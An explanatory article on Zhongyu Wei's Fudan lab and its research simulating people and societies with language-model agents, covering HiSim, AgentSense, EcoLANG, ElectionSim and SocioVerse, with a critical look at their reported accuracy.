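# Zhongyu Wei's research on social simulation with language-model agents at Fudan University

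## The lab and its three kinds of social simulation

Social simulation uses computer models of people to study how groups and societies behave. Zhongyu Wei, an associate professor at the School of Data Science of Fudan University in Shanghai, uses large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simulate the people. His field is natural language processing, and he directs the Data Intelligence and Social Computing Lab (Fudan DISC). The Research Institute of Intelligent Complex Systems (2021), a Fudan institute where he is also a member, lists a 2014 doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and a postdoctoral post at the University of Texas at Dallas.

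The lab simulates people for practical reasons. In *From Individual to Society* (2024), the lab's survey of the research literature, Mou, Ding and colleagues point out that questionnaires and psychological experiments yield authentic data but are expensive, hard to scale up and ethically constrained. A researcher could try out a question or a policy on simulated people first. Wei led the chapter on social simulation in *Reclaiming the Value of Thinking* (2026), Fudan University's yearly review of AI in the humanities and social sciences. The chapter describes the goal as a "digital experiment field", in which researchers can rerun a social process under changed conditions. Both uses depend on how closely simulated people answer and act like real ones.

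Wei's group studied politicians before it turned to simulation. Xinyi Mou, one of Wei's doctoral students and the survey's lead author, lists as her first publication a 2021 paper that modeled legislators from their votes and public statements. A 2023 paper introduced UPPAM, a model that represents political actors through their language. The group's first simulation was HiSim, a 2024 model of social movements on Twitter. According to Xinnong Zhang, another doctoral student, ElectionSim (simulated voters) and AgentSense (a test of agents' social skills) came out in October 2024, the survey in December, and SocioVerse, a general simulation framework, in April 2025. ACM Computing Surveys accepted the survey in February 2026.

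### Agents, rules and algorithmic fidelity

A language model by itself only continues a text. A researcher turns it into an LLM agent, which can act as a simulated person, by giving it a profile, a memory and a set of possible actions. Mou and colleagues divide such an agent into four modules (profile, memory, planning and action) and illustrate the profile with David, a white 29-year-old engineer. If a neighbor asks David to sign a petition against a new factory, the model's input includes his profile and the neighbor's message, which is part of his short-term memory. His long-term memory contains his past experiences. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program retrieves only the entries relevant to the message. It also occasionally condenses many entries into a general one, such as that David distrusts the local council. Planning is the reasoning before the action,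 either about the neighbor's feelings ("empathetic" planning) or from David's own beliefs ("subjective" planning). The action may come from a fixed list (sign or decline) or be open-ended, such as a written reply.

Few systems have all of this. Most of the individual simulations that Mou and colleagues list have no planning module, and most have only short-term memory. The "agent" is often just a short description followed by a question.

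Agent-based models (ABMs) are much older. Their agents follow fixed rules or formulas, and group patterns arise from the interaction. In a well-known model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, every agent holds an opinion in the form of a number between 0 and 1. At each step it replaces that number with the average of all opinions that lie within a distance ε of its own:

x_i(t+1) = the mean of x_j(t) over all agents j with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε

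With a small ε the population settles into separate camps, and with a large one it reaches consensus, although the formula specifies neither outcome. Such models take little computing power, and the researcher knows exactly why each agent moved. But they represent David only as a number, so he cannot read a petition. *From Individual to Society* (MBZUAI, 2025), the abstract of a talk Wei gave in Abu Dhabi, cites this difficulty with complex behavior as the reason for turning to language models, which allow more accurate individuals and more flexible groups. However, nobody wrote down the rule an LLM agent follows, so researchers have to measure how closely the agent resembles people.

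That likeness is usually called algorithmic fidelity, a term from *Out of One, Many* by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), published in Political Analysis in 2023. They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human subgroups. They assume that a language model contains many distributions of answers and that the right description of a person selects among them.

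In one example, they gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a few first-person sentences describing the speaker as conservative, a strong Republican, white, male, upper-class and young. The text stopped where this person was about to list four words for supporters of the Democratic Party. GPT-3 continued with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The researchers did this for every participant in a real survey, then hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 word lists, some written by humans and some generated. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's.

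Argyle and colleagues set four criteria for generated data. The answers should pass for human, a reader should be able to infer the speaker's background from them, they should follow naturally from the description, and the data should show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behavior as human data. Argyle and colleagues ask for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups, but set no numerical threshold for any criterion.

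To estimate how a whole population would vote, they proposed "silicon sampling". Let B stand for a person's background and V for a vote. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds B.

A model trained on internet text gives a skewed estimate of P(B), how common each kind of person is. The researchers therefore took the backgrounds from the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, and used the model only for P(V | B). This corrects the make-up of the sample but not any errors in the model's answers for a particular group.

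Argyle and colleagues said explicitly that fidelity in this sense does not mean that a model can simulate a specific individual. Mou and colleagues use the term more loosely, for agents' ability to reproduce the responses of "corresponding individuals". The difference matters for the lab's program because a model can get a group's distribution right while assigning the answers to the wrong members. Even for groups, fidelity depends on the question and the place. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites results for the eleventh round of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label in the description and 0.52 with one. The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of generating respondents with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and both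 diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

### Individual, scenario and society simulation

Mou and colleagues sort the literature into three types. One type, individual simulation, imitates a single person or a type of person, without interaction between agents. Its targets are either demographics or characters. A demographic is a group with a shared trait, such as farmers or people with the personality type INTJ. The agent represents what is typical of the group, roughly the center of its members' opinions. Characters are particular people, real or invented, and researchers have imitated Beethoven, Harry Potter and the Monkey King of Chinese legend.

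Developers can make a model simulate its target by prompting or by training. Prompting describes the person in the input, often with an opening such as "You are a...", and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Most demographic simulations work this way. But the description has to fit into the model's context window, and the model's preset role as an assistant interferes with the role it should play. Training changes the parameters through continued pre-training on texts by or about the person, fine-tuning on sample dialogues, or reinforcement learning that rewards answers that suit the persona. It needs far more material per person, which is easiest to find for famous people. One team, for example, trained a model on a philosopher's works.

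Scenario simulation sets a small group of agents to work toward a goal in a defined setting. It has four components:

- **Environment:** the information fixed at the start (in a simulated court, the case), the changing state that agents observe, the history of the run, and any outside tools, such as a program that executes code.
- **Roles:** participants do the work, while directors plan it, coordinate it or combine the results.
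- **Organization:** the relations between agents may stay fixed or change during the run, and may be layered, centered on one coordinator, or decentralized.
- **Communication:** agents exchange ordinary language or structured formats such as code, and they cooperate or compete.

AI Hospital, a system Wei co-authored, shows how these fit together. LLMs play intern doctors who must reach a diagnosis, and a chief physician agent assesses their performance. The agents follow predetermined stages, communicate through a central role, and use both free text and structured records.

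Success here is judged by the quality of the diagnosis. For scenario simulation, Mou and colleagues ask whether agents can cooperate like humans "or even surpass human performance". A team of programming agents that writes better software than people do would meet that goal but fail as a simulation of programmers. Much of the literature on scenario simulation is therefore about completing tasks, and little of it addresses whether agents can replace human subjects.

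Society simulation brings together many diverse agents, without giving them a task to complete, and researchers study the collective result. The first component is *composition*, the make-up of the population. To simulate a rumor on a social media platform, for example, researchers can invent the users, take them from an existing dataset, or sample them to match the real distribution of traits such as age and party. Some model a few opinion leaders in detail and everyone else crudely, since a small number of accounts produces most of the content.

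The *network* determines whom the rumor can reach. Its links may be random, copied from a real platform, or generated on the assumption that similar people connect (homophily). *Social influence* is the rumor's effect on the people who receive it, which varies from person to person and is stronger when the sender has status. Most systems model the recipient's response by putting the recipient's profile, memory and incoming message in one prompt. The last component, *outcomes*, can be statistics, such as the share of users who believe the rumor, or patterns, such as echo chambers and new social norms.

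### Whether the three form a progression

Mou and colleagues describe the three types as progressive. Individual simulation is the foundation of the other two, and a society could in theory contain countless scenarios. They also describe a trade-off in which the agents become more numerous and diverse, but each less detailed, from individual to society simulation.

Cost explains most of this trade-off, since the model has to process every extra line of each agent's biography at every step. AgentTorch, a simulation of disease and unemployment, drew on census profiles of 8.4 million people. It kept only the most common characteristics of each and replaced information on an agent's neighbors with statistics for the community. Joon Sung Park and colleagues instead built agents from interviews with about a thousand real people, one interview per agent. Mou and colleagues class that work as society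 simulation too, although it has more detail per person than many simulations of a single character. Researchers can therefore simulate more people in detail as computing gets cheaper or when someone pays for the interviews.

The idea that each kind of simulation is a foundation for the next holds up better. An election forecast from simulated voters is hard to trust if the individual voters don't answer like real ones, unless their errors happen to cancel out. Scenario simulation is an odd middle step, though, because a society simulation needs agents that talk and react like people, and skill at writing software or diagnosing patients doesn't prepare them for that. AgentSense, which tests agents in everyday social situations, is closer to what a middle step would require.

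### Cases on the boundary

The categories overlap, and at least seven works appear in two of the tables in which Mou and colleagues list representative works. Five are under both individual and society simulation: Argyle and colleagues' study, John Horton's experiments with simulated economic subjects, the macroeconomic model EconAgent, a study called *Random Silicon Sampling*, and Generative Agents, a virtual village of 25 characters. The fake-news model FPS and a study of collaborating agents, MachineSoM, are under both scenario and society simulation.

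The equation for silicon sampling shows why the study by Argyle and colleagues appears in both the individual and the society table. The term P(V | B) represents the answer of a person with a given background, which is an individual simulation of the demographic kind. Summed over the population, the same answers give an estimate of public opinion, which makes the study a society simulation. The agents are the same in both cases and never meet. The classification depends on whether the researcher wants to know about a type of person or about the population as a whole. Horton's experiments, EconAgent and *Random Silicon Sampling* fit the same pattern, since the society table lists composition and outcomes for them but leaves network and social influence blank. Of the five works in both tables, only Generative Agents has all four components.

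Mou and colleagues count the lab's own ElectionSim as society simulation, although they note that it treats individuals as independent and adds up their choices. They define individual simulation as work without interaction between agents, so ElectionSim would belong there by that definition. Its scale and purpose still fit society simulation, since it models an election result with a large population of simulated voters.

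The survey lists FPS in both its scenario and society tables, but by the survey's own definitions it is a society simulation, because its agents have no common goal and only talk to each other about a rumor. Yuhan Liu and colleagues (2024) built the model in *From Skepticism to Acceptance* to follow how attitudes toward fake news change. According to *Ahead of the Spread* (2026), a later paper on detecting fake news, each FPS agent has a personality, short- and long-term memory and a capacity for reflection. The agents exchange opinions and update their attitudes day by day, and the researchers try out interventions along the way. The scenario table places FPS among task-driven scientific applications, presumably because countering fake news is a task, but that task belongs to the researchers, not the agents. Interaction doesn't decide the category, because both categories require it. Scale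 doesn't either, because the society table puts FPS between 10 and 100 agents, which is neither a small team nor a population.

The survey classifies Werewolf and Avalon, games of hidden identity, as scenario simulation and the Prisoner's Dilemma as society simulation, though all three involve a handful of agents with clear objectives under fixed rules. Asking whose goal it is also helps explain this split. Researchers usually use Werewolf to study how well the agents play, and the Prisoner's Dilemma to study how far they trust and cooperate, though some Werewolf and Avalon papers also examine trust and leadership.

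Scale is the weakest criterion for distinguishing the three kinds of simulation. Of the roughly sixty works in the society table, eighteen used ten agents or fewer, and even a two-player game with a payoff matrix can count as a society simulation. The three kinds differ mainly in purpose. Interaction reliably separates only scenario simulation, which requires it, from individual simulation, which by definition has none.

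The three labels are thus a poor guide to how a given system works, and the lists of components are more useful. For any society simulation, one can ask whether each of the four components comes from data, comes from an assumption, or is missing. ElectionSim has a composition and an outcome but no network or social influence. If its totals match a real election, that is evidence about its simulated voters but not about how voters persuade one another. HiSim, which takes the links between users from Twitter, has all four components, so its results can be wrong for more reasons.

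## Simulating individuals and their interaction

In *Identity-Driven Hierarchical Role-Playing Agents*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), including Wei, sought a compromise between prompting, which is imprecise, and training a separate model for every character. They drew on identity theory from sociology, which treats the self as a set of identities such as parent, doctor or progressive. They trained a small module for each identity and combined modules to simulate a person.

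The modules use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two small matrices B and A. In each layer the weights become

W = W₀ + Σ w_k · B_k A_k, summed over the identities k in that layer

Sun and colleagues built thirteen modules on Llama-2-7b, a small open model. Ten represent high and low versions of the Big Five personality traits, and three represent professions (artist, doctor and programmer). They trained the modules on 20,685 dialogues that ChatGPT wrote. Personality and profession modules are in alternating layers, which keeps them separate. If the user selects "programmer" and "low agreeableness", a mask sets the weights for every other identity to zero.

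In a test of professional knowledge, scored from 1 to 5, the programmer agent got 4.95 on programming and 2.00 or less on art and medicine. Low scores outside the profession are desirable because a real programmer can't answer questions meant for a doctor. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogues gave 3.90 on programming.

Free conversation was harder for the agents. When ChatGPT was used to identify an agent's identities from each dialogue, it recognized the profession in only 14.5% of cases. That is three times the rate for the unmodified Llama-2 (4.8%) but below the rate for ChatGPT's own role-playing (19.3%). Accuracy fell for every model as the number of identities rose. The modules outperformed ChatGPT at playing most of the unpleasant traits, which Sun and colleagues attribute to ChatGPT's ethical constraints. Since ChatGPT also wrote the training dialogues and graded the answers,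 the scores measure how closely an agent matches how ChatGPT represents a doctor or a disagreeable person.

### AgentSense

Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSense*, tested whether agents can handle social situations in which each participant wants something different. They took the situations from film and television scripts, hoping for more variety than researchers would invent themselves. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, split the scripts into scenes, wrote a background for each and listed every character's goals. When a character knew something the others didn't, GPT-4o turned it into private information and a multiple-choice question.

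A model might remember the film, so GPT-4o also replaced identifying places and details, and the researchers filled the roles with invented characters of suitable age and occupation. Six graduate students checked the goals and the private information. This produced 245 templates with five casts each, or 1,225 scenarios, of which 363 involve private information. When asked to name the original script from the background, the models succeeded at most 7% of the time.

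The agents talk for about 15 turns, in random order. Each agent then says whether it reached its goals, and the other agents say whether they think it did. Three outside models (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72b and Llama-3-70b) also read the conversation and vote, and their majority vote is the main score. To measure how well the agents infer private information, the researchers ask each agent the multiple-choice questions about the others.

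GPT-4o agents reached 88.4% of their goals and answered 76.9% of the questions correctly. Qwen2.5-14b, a much smaller Chinese model, came close with 88.1% and 75.0%, while Llama-2-13b scored 30.9% and 28.6%. All models did well at cooperating and maintaining relationships. They did worst at competing and resolving conflicts, where they also overrated their own success. Most gave away their own secrets easily.

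The figure for private information is less impressive than it looks. In a control test with 100 questions, GPT-4o answered 62% correctly from the background alone, so the conversation added only around 15 percentage points. The test also relied on GPT-4o itself, which wrote the scenarios and was part of the jury.

A further measure, the profile sensitivity index, is the spread of a model's scores when different characters play the same template. It was 7.0 points for GPT-4o's goal scores and 21.9 for Llama-2-7b's. Mou and colleagues count a low value as a strength because it means the model's social skill is stable. It is less clearly a strength for simulating people, because a shy teenager and an experienced negotiator should not do equally well in a quarrel. An agent that succeeds whoever it plays may be making little use of its profile. AgentSense measures social competence, which a simulated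 person needs, but real people often fail at these tasks.

### HiSim: core users and ordinary users

HiSim simulates how opinions change among a thousand agents, rather than how a handful of agents reach goals. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) use it to try to predict how attitudes on Twitter shift after an event sets off a social movement. This is an early result, obtained with GPT-3.5, and a later audit, PIMMUR, included the simulation among those it examined.

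Since a few accounts produce most of the content, HiSim saves money by running a language model only for 300 "core users". An agent-based model controls the other 700, the "ordinary users". The core users are the 100 most retweeted accounts and 200 active accounts from their networks. The researchers drew the ordinary users at random from everyone else who tweeted during the event.

Simulating one event cost 20 to 30 dollars. Nearly all the running time went into calls to the language model, so more ordinary users would have added little time. The cost of labeling real tweets for comparison limited the number of ordinary users to 700. SocioVerse, the lab's later framework, also uses formula-driven agents.

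### One round of the simulation

The published example of a prompt is for an influential activist at noon on January 7, 2018, during the Golden Globe Awards. One round goes like this:

1. The prompt begins with a profile, which GPT-3.5 writes from the real user's biography and earlier tweets. It covers political leaning, type of account, activity, influence and one of five communication roles, from "idea starter" to "viewer".
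2. The program adds memories. Some come from the user's real tweets before the event, and others record what the agent and the accounts it can see have done since the simulation began. The program picks them by recency, relevance, importance and urgency.
3. Next come the news (guests at the awards wore black in solidarity with victims of sexual violence), a timeline of recent tweets and any replies to the agent.
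4. The model writes a short thought and chooses an action: post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing. The activist retweets a message praising the guests.
5. GPT-3.5 labels the stance of the text, which gives the sign of an attitude score. TextBlob, a sentiment-analysis tool, supplies the strength. The score lies between −1 (strongly against) and 1 (strongly for).
6. The ordinary users, who neither read nor write, adjust their own scores in response to the scores of others.

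Three functions govern the last step. The *selection function* determines which agents J influence user i in this round. The *message function* turns the attitude of each such agent j into a message m_j. In most of the formulas the agents are simply honest, so m_j = a_j. The *update function* then changes the user's attitude in response to the set of messages M_i:

a_i(t+1) = a_i(t) + f_update(a_i(t), M_i(t))

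In the bounded confidence model of Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues, the selection function picks one random agent j whose attitude differs from a_i by less than a threshold ε. The user then moves part of the way toward it, with a step size α between 0 and 1:

a_i(t+1) = a_i(t) + α · (a_j(t) − a_i(t))

In an example with invented numbers, a user has an attitude of 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 and a step size of 0.5, and two other agents have attitudes of 0.5 and −0.6. Only the first agent can influence the user, because its attitude is 0.3 away while the second agent's is 0.8 away. The user's new attitude is 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.35.

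The values that Mou and colleagues fitted to real data make users much more stubborn. The step size was 0.10 for MeToo and 0.15 for the other two movements. For those two, the threshold was only 0.10, so the user in the example would ignore both agents. As written, the formula also allows the partner to be anyone in the system, whereas core users see only accounts they follow.

The researchers tried four other formulas for the ordinary users, including the Hegselmann–Krause average described earlier. In the relative agreement model, influence fades gradually as opinions get further apart. The social judgment model adds repulsion, so a very distant opinion pushes the user further away. A model by Jan Lorenz and colleagues includes reinforcement, in which a message strengthens an attitude that already points the same way. It also makes extreme attitudes harder to change.

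### The test on three movements

To test HiSim, Mou and colleagues built a benchmark, SoMoSiMu-Bench, from the tweets of 1,000 users in each of six periods of about a week. For MeToo, the two periods cover Alyssa Milano's first call in October 2017 and the Golden Globes three months later. For *Roe v. Wade*, they cover the leak of the Supreme Court's draft opinion in May 2022 and the ruling in June. For Black Lives Matter, they are successive weeks after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

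The micro-level test covers only the core users. The program gave each agent the real context of a tweet and compared its response with what the user had done. The accuracies look high until one compares them with the make-up of the data. Almost all the real tweets supported the movement, and most were retweets, so a program that always gave the commonest answer would have scored higher on both counts:

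| Movement | Stance: agents | Stance: always "support" | Post or retweet: agents | Post or retweet: always "retweet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeToo | 96.8% | 97.8% | 73.1% | 80.9% |
| *Roe v. Wade* | 94.3% | 98.1% | 66.7% | 93.5% |
| Black Lives Matter | 89.9% | 96.2% | 78.0% | 91.3% |

For stance, the macro F1 score, which weights rare and common answers equally, was between 0.34 and 0.37, compared with about 0.33 for always answering "support". The agents could therefore identify which side a movement's supporters were on, but the test contains little evidence that they could tell one user from another. They also rarely produced personal testimony, since they have no experiences outside Twitter.

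For the macro-level test, the researchers ran 14 rounds and compared the average attitude over time with the real one. They fitted the formulas to the first event of each movement, with all 1,000 users on formulas, and tested them on the second event. They then ran the second event again with the language model in charge of the 300 core users. The table gives the correlation between the simulated and the real trend, first for formulas alone and then for the hybrid:

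| Formula for ordinary users | MeToo | *Roe v. Wade* | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence | 0.48 → 0.70 | −0.78 → 0.36 | −0.44 → 0.12 |
| Hegselmann–Krause | 0.03 → 0.65 | −0.75 → −0.08 | −0.30 → −0.24 |
| Relative agreement | −0.07 → 0.72 | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.61 |
| Social judgment | 0.20 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.45 → 0.52 |
| Lorenz | −0.47 → 0.61 | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.44 → 0.51 |

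The hybrid followed the trend better in all 15 comparisons, both on the first measure and on dynamic time warping, which tolerates small shifts in timing. The spread of opinions also came closer to reality in 13, but the error in the average attitude grew in eight. With the Hegselmann–Krause formula on Black Lives Matter, that error rose from 0.008 to 0.058. The language model tends to write with a clear stance, so it made the population too favorable to the movement.

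The hybrid's better trends are the paper's strongest result, but the comparison favors it because its core users receive the news, while a pure formula model cannot take in an outside event. A formula model that also accounted for the news would have been a fairer comparison. For the Golden Globes, the researchers also told the agents that President Trump had endorsed Roy Moore, a politician facing allegations of sexual misconduct, because the real tweets discussed it. Someone forecasting the week in advance might not have known to include that.

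The results also depend on the language model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the correlation for MeToo with bounded confidence from 0.70 to 0.44, but raised the correlation for *Roe v. Wade* with the Lorenz formula from 0.76 to 0.88.

Mou and colleagues then used HiSim for an experiment that would be hard to run on the real Twitter. Over the rounds, agents' posts became more similar to what they read, which the researchers interpret as an echo chamber. In the MeToo simulation, they tried to break it up by showing agents opposing opinions, showing them neutral ones, or encouraging discussion under public hashtags. Opposing opinions left the posts least similar to what the agents had read (0.855, against 0.896 with hashtags) but made them the most toxic (0.143 against 0.116). The researchers had no real intervention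 to compare these results with. Some of the similarity may come from the language model, since agents with little to read sometimes retweeted themselves for several rounds in a row.

In HiSim, core users influence ordinary users but are never influenced by them, which limits all these findings. The researchers left out the reverse influence because they considered it subtle. As a result, the 300 core users behave exactly as they would if the other 700 did not exist, and HiSim can't represent a movement in which thousands of small accounts force prominent ones to respond.

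The other limit is that the "real" attitudes are themselves estimates by GPT-3.5 and TextBlob, which also scored the simulated tweets. GPT-3.5 played the core users as well. If the tools make the same error on real and simulated tweets, comparing the two would not reveal it. The researchers checked 100 random samples per category by hand and found agreement of 0.93 for stance, which suggests that the tools usually get the direction of an attitude right. Their estimates of its strength are more doubtful, because a tweet can express firm support in neutral words.

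### EcoLANG: a shorter language for agents

HiSim saves money by running the language model for fewer users. *OASIS*, a platform from other developers for simulating social networks such as X and Reddit, runs a model for every user but uses a more efficient system, which can handle up to a million users. In *EcoLANG*, Mou, Qian and colleagues (2025) used OASIS and tried to save money by reducing the amount of text. Agents tend to write long, repetitive tweets where a person would write a short one, and each tweet costs money both when an agent writes it and when others read it.

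The method has two parts. The first shrinks the vocabulary. The program groups words with similar meanings with the help of WordNet, a dictionary database, and gives each word w a score:

R(w) = λ_freq · F(w) + λ_token · (1 − L(w))

F(w) is the word's rank by frequency, L(w) is its rank by length, and the two λ values set their relative importance. Common, short words score highest, so the program keeps "need" but may drop "indispensable". It keeps the highest-scoring words in each group and prevents the model from using tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) outside the reduced set. Depending on the simulation, this left 25% or 38% of the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the agents.

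The second part imitates natural selection to find style rules, such as using simple sentences or replacing long words with hashtags. Agents hold everyday conversations under different rules. The program scores each conversation on brevity, clarity and how well the speaker fits the assigned personality, using GPT-4o to judge the last two. It keeps the better half of the rules and combines and alters rules to replace the rest. After five generations, it adds the best rule to every agent's prompt.

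Mou and colleagues tested the language on two of HiSim's events and on PHEME, a collection of 196 real Twitter discussions about rumors. The agents' tweets became 20% shorter on PHEME and 25% shorter on HiSim, which is the reduction behind the paper's headline figure of over 20%. Total tokens fell by only about 3% and 6%, because most of what the model processes is the prompt, which includes profiles, memories and instructions. The rules alone shortened tweets by 24% and 30%, whereas the smaller vocabulary alone made tweets on PHEME slightly longer.

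Accuracy did not fall. Agreement with the real users' stance stayed at 66% on PHEME and 70% on HiSim, and agreement on whether a user ended up believing the rumor rose from 42% to 46%. Even so, the simulation was still wrong about more than half of its users' beliefs, so it had little accuracy to lose. The shorter tweets were also closer in length to real ones. Formal languages did worse. With KQML, a message format for software agents from the 1990s, agreement on stance in the rumor discussions dropped to 58%.

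The rules also shortened tweets when the researchers transferred them to two other models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Mou and colleagues describe the gain in efficiency as not yet "transformative", since every agent still calls the model just as often. They plan to combine the shorter language with hybrid systems, which reduce the number of calls. They have already tried this with AgentTorch, in which a few typical agents answer for everyone. The combination saved more tokens, but the agents' tweets became less varied and less accurate.

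## Simulating the opinions of whole populations

ElectionSim and its successor SocioVerse give a questionnaire to as many as 331,836 agents, one at a time. The agents do not interact, unlike those in HiSim and EcoLANG, which simulate people who read and answer one another. Both use the silicon sampling method of Argyle and colleagues, but each agent also corresponds to a real social media account, whose posts can go into the prompt along with traits such as age, race and party.

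### The user pool

For *ElectionSim*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) started with 171 million tweets from 2020. They removed non-English posts, accounts with too few posts, and repetitive accounts, which are often bots or advertisers. They then sampled 30 posts from each of the remaining 1,006,517 users. For *SocioVerse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reused this pool and added 9,158,404 users of Rednote, a Chinese platform whose parent company employs two of the coauthors. The Rednote users have only about 4.5 posts each.

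The accounts don't list traits such as age or party, so the researchers had to infer them. Three large language models labeled 10,000 users on each platform based on their posts. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on the majority vote and used them to label everyone else. SocioVerse has 15 traits: age, gender, vocation, race, income, education, type of settlement, region, employment, marital status, religion, party, ideology, Big Five personality and hobbies. According to the main text, each has its own classifier, but the appendix lists only five for X and four for Rednote. Language models label the other traits, and only for users included in a simulation.

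On X, the classifiers' accuracy ranges from 78% for race to 90% for age. If the errors were independent, all five labels would be correct for about 42% of users. Accuracy is measured against the judgments of language models and human annotators, not the users' own statements.

ElectionSim's data doesn't include users' locations. An agent "living in Ohio" is a user whose traits match part of Ohio's population. Zhang and colleagues note that some of the English posts may come from other countries, such as Britain.

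### Iterative proportional fitting

Twitter users are not representative of American voters, so ElectionSim draws a different sample from its pool of users for each state. It takes each state's make-up by sex, age and race from the Census Bureau, and data on party and ideology from the American National Election Studies (ANES). But the researchers can't work out how many Republican women live in a state from the separate totals for women and Republicans.

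Iterative proportional fitting estimates such combinations. It starts with a rough table, called the seed, and scales the rows and columns in turn until their totals match the known ones. If x_ij is the number in row i and column j, v_i the target for the row and w_j the target for the column, one pass consists of two steps:

1. x_ij ← x_ij · v_i / (current total of row i)
2. x_ij ← x_ij · w_j / (current total of column j)

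Suppose the seed contains 30 men, 10 of them with a college degree, and 70 women, 30 of them with a degree. The real population is half male and half female, and 40% have a degree. The first step multiplies the men by 50/30 and the women by 50/70. That leaves 38.1 people with a degree, so the second step multiplies them by 40/38.1 and the others by 60/61.9:

| | Men, college | Men, no college | Women, college | Women, no college |
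|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| After matching sex | 16.7 | 33.3 | 21.4 | 28.6 |
| After matching education | 17.5 | 32.3 | 22.5 | 27.7 |

The education totals are now exact, but there are 49.8 men instead of 50. Further passes remove this gap. The method preserves the relationship between the traits in the seed. Men's odds of having a degree are two-thirds of women's in both the first row (10/20 against 30/40) and the last. If the seed has the wrong relationship between, say, race and party, the method will not correct it. Zhang and colleagues do not specify their seed.

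The researchers fitted five traits per state, which gives 480 possible combinations. The fitting procedure did not converge in most states, but 888 of the 918 totals came within 5% of their targets. The targets for party and ideology are uncertain. The ANES interviewed 8,280 people, about 160 per state on average. The researchers treat each state's respondents as representative because the survey selects addresses at random.

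### The four parts of SocioVerse

SocioVerse turns this procedure into a general framework with four parts, each meant to bring one aspect of a simulation closer to reality:

- **Social environment:** what the agents know about the world, including population statistics, current news and a personal feed of posts.
- **User engine:** the pool, the trait labels and the sampling.
- **Scenario engine:** the form of the simulation, which can be a questionnaire, an interview, a behavioral experiment or free interaction on social media.
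- **Behavior engine:** the models that produce the responses. These can be general or specially trained language models, or formula-driven agents for less influential users, as in HiSim.

In a simulated election poll, the user engine selects the voters, the social environment adds information about the candidates, the scenario engine supplies the questions, and the behavior engine generates the answers.

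Zhang and colleagues say that they have implemented only part of this design. All three of their experiments are questionnaires, so none tests the interviews, the behavioral experiments or the interaction between agents. The second version of the paper, posted on April 23, 2025, is still labeled "work in progress". The public release, *SocioVerse User Pool* on Hugging Face, contains samples for the three experiments but only IDs and inferred labels for the million X users. Anyone repeating the full procedure has to obtain the posts from X.

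### The presidential election

In ElectionSim, Zhang and colleagues first tested how well language models simulate individual voters. They used 1,000 ANES respondents because nobody knows how the Twitter users voted. They gave a language model 12 traits of each respondent and had it predict their survey answers. GPT-4o got 76% of all answers right, and 81% on six questions closely related to voting. Its macro F1 scores, which are more sensitive to rare answers, were much lower (56 and 61). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at simulating minority opinions.

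They then simulated all 50 states and Washington, DC. Each prompt stated that the year was 2020 and gave the agent a state, a set of traits, some of the user's posts and a short description of the candidates. With the model Qwen2.5-72b and one agent per 1,000 inhabitants, the simulation correctly predicted the winner in 47 of the 51 contests and in 12 of 15 battleground states.

SocioVerse reports the same result for Qwen, which got 47 contests and 12 battlegrounds right. DeepSeek-V3 also got 47 contests right, with 13 battlegrounds, while Llama-3-70b got 43 and 11 right. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long chains of reasoning, got only about two-thirds of the battlegrounds right, which the researchers attribute to "overthinking".

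SocioVerse doesn't state the election year, but it was almost certainly 2020, as in ElectionSim. For all three models in its ablation test, the results with random sampling match ElectionSim's to three decimal places.

Most states vote for the same party every time, so 47 out of 51 is less impressive than it sounds. According to USAFacts' *What are the current swing states*, Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin went from Republican to Democratic in 2020. They were the only states to change sides, so someone who simply repeated the 2016 result would have got 46 contests right:

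| Election | Method | All 51 contests | 15 battlegrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Each state repeats 2016 | 46 | 10 |
| 2020 | ElectionSim, Qwen, one agent per 10,000 people | 46 | 11 |
| 2020 | ElectionSim, Qwen, one agent per 1,000 people | 47 | 12 |
| 2020 | SocioVerse, DeepSeek-V3 | 47 | 13 |
| 2024 | Each state repeats 2020 | 45 | 9 |
| 2024 | ElectionSim | – | 12 |

In 2020, the simulations beat the simple guess by one contest overall and by two or three among the battlegrounds. The language models may also have learned the outcome from their training data, since they all came out in 2024 or later and that data covers the years after the election. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by excluding posts from November 2020 onward. They acknowledge "some degree of knowledge leakage" in the runs without posts, and suggest that this explains why GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse once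 the posts were added.

The 2024 forecast in ElectionSim's appendix avoids this problem because the paper appeared before the vote. Checked against the National Archives' *2024 Electoral College Results*, the forecast picked the right winner in 12 of the 15 battleground states, three more than repeating the 2020 winners would have. It correctly predicted that Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would switch to Trump, but missed Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania. This is better evidence than ElectionSim's result for 2020, even though there are few states and the forecast relied on voter data from 2020 and 2022.

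The vote shares were much further off. In New Hampshire, the simulation put Harris 33 points ahead, but USAFacts lists the state among those decided by three points or less. The paper's summary is also wrong to give Harris eight battlegrounds and "a certain advantage", since the state-by-state table gives her seven. If all other states had voted as they actually did, the winners in that table would have given Trump 272 electoral votes, enough for the presidency.

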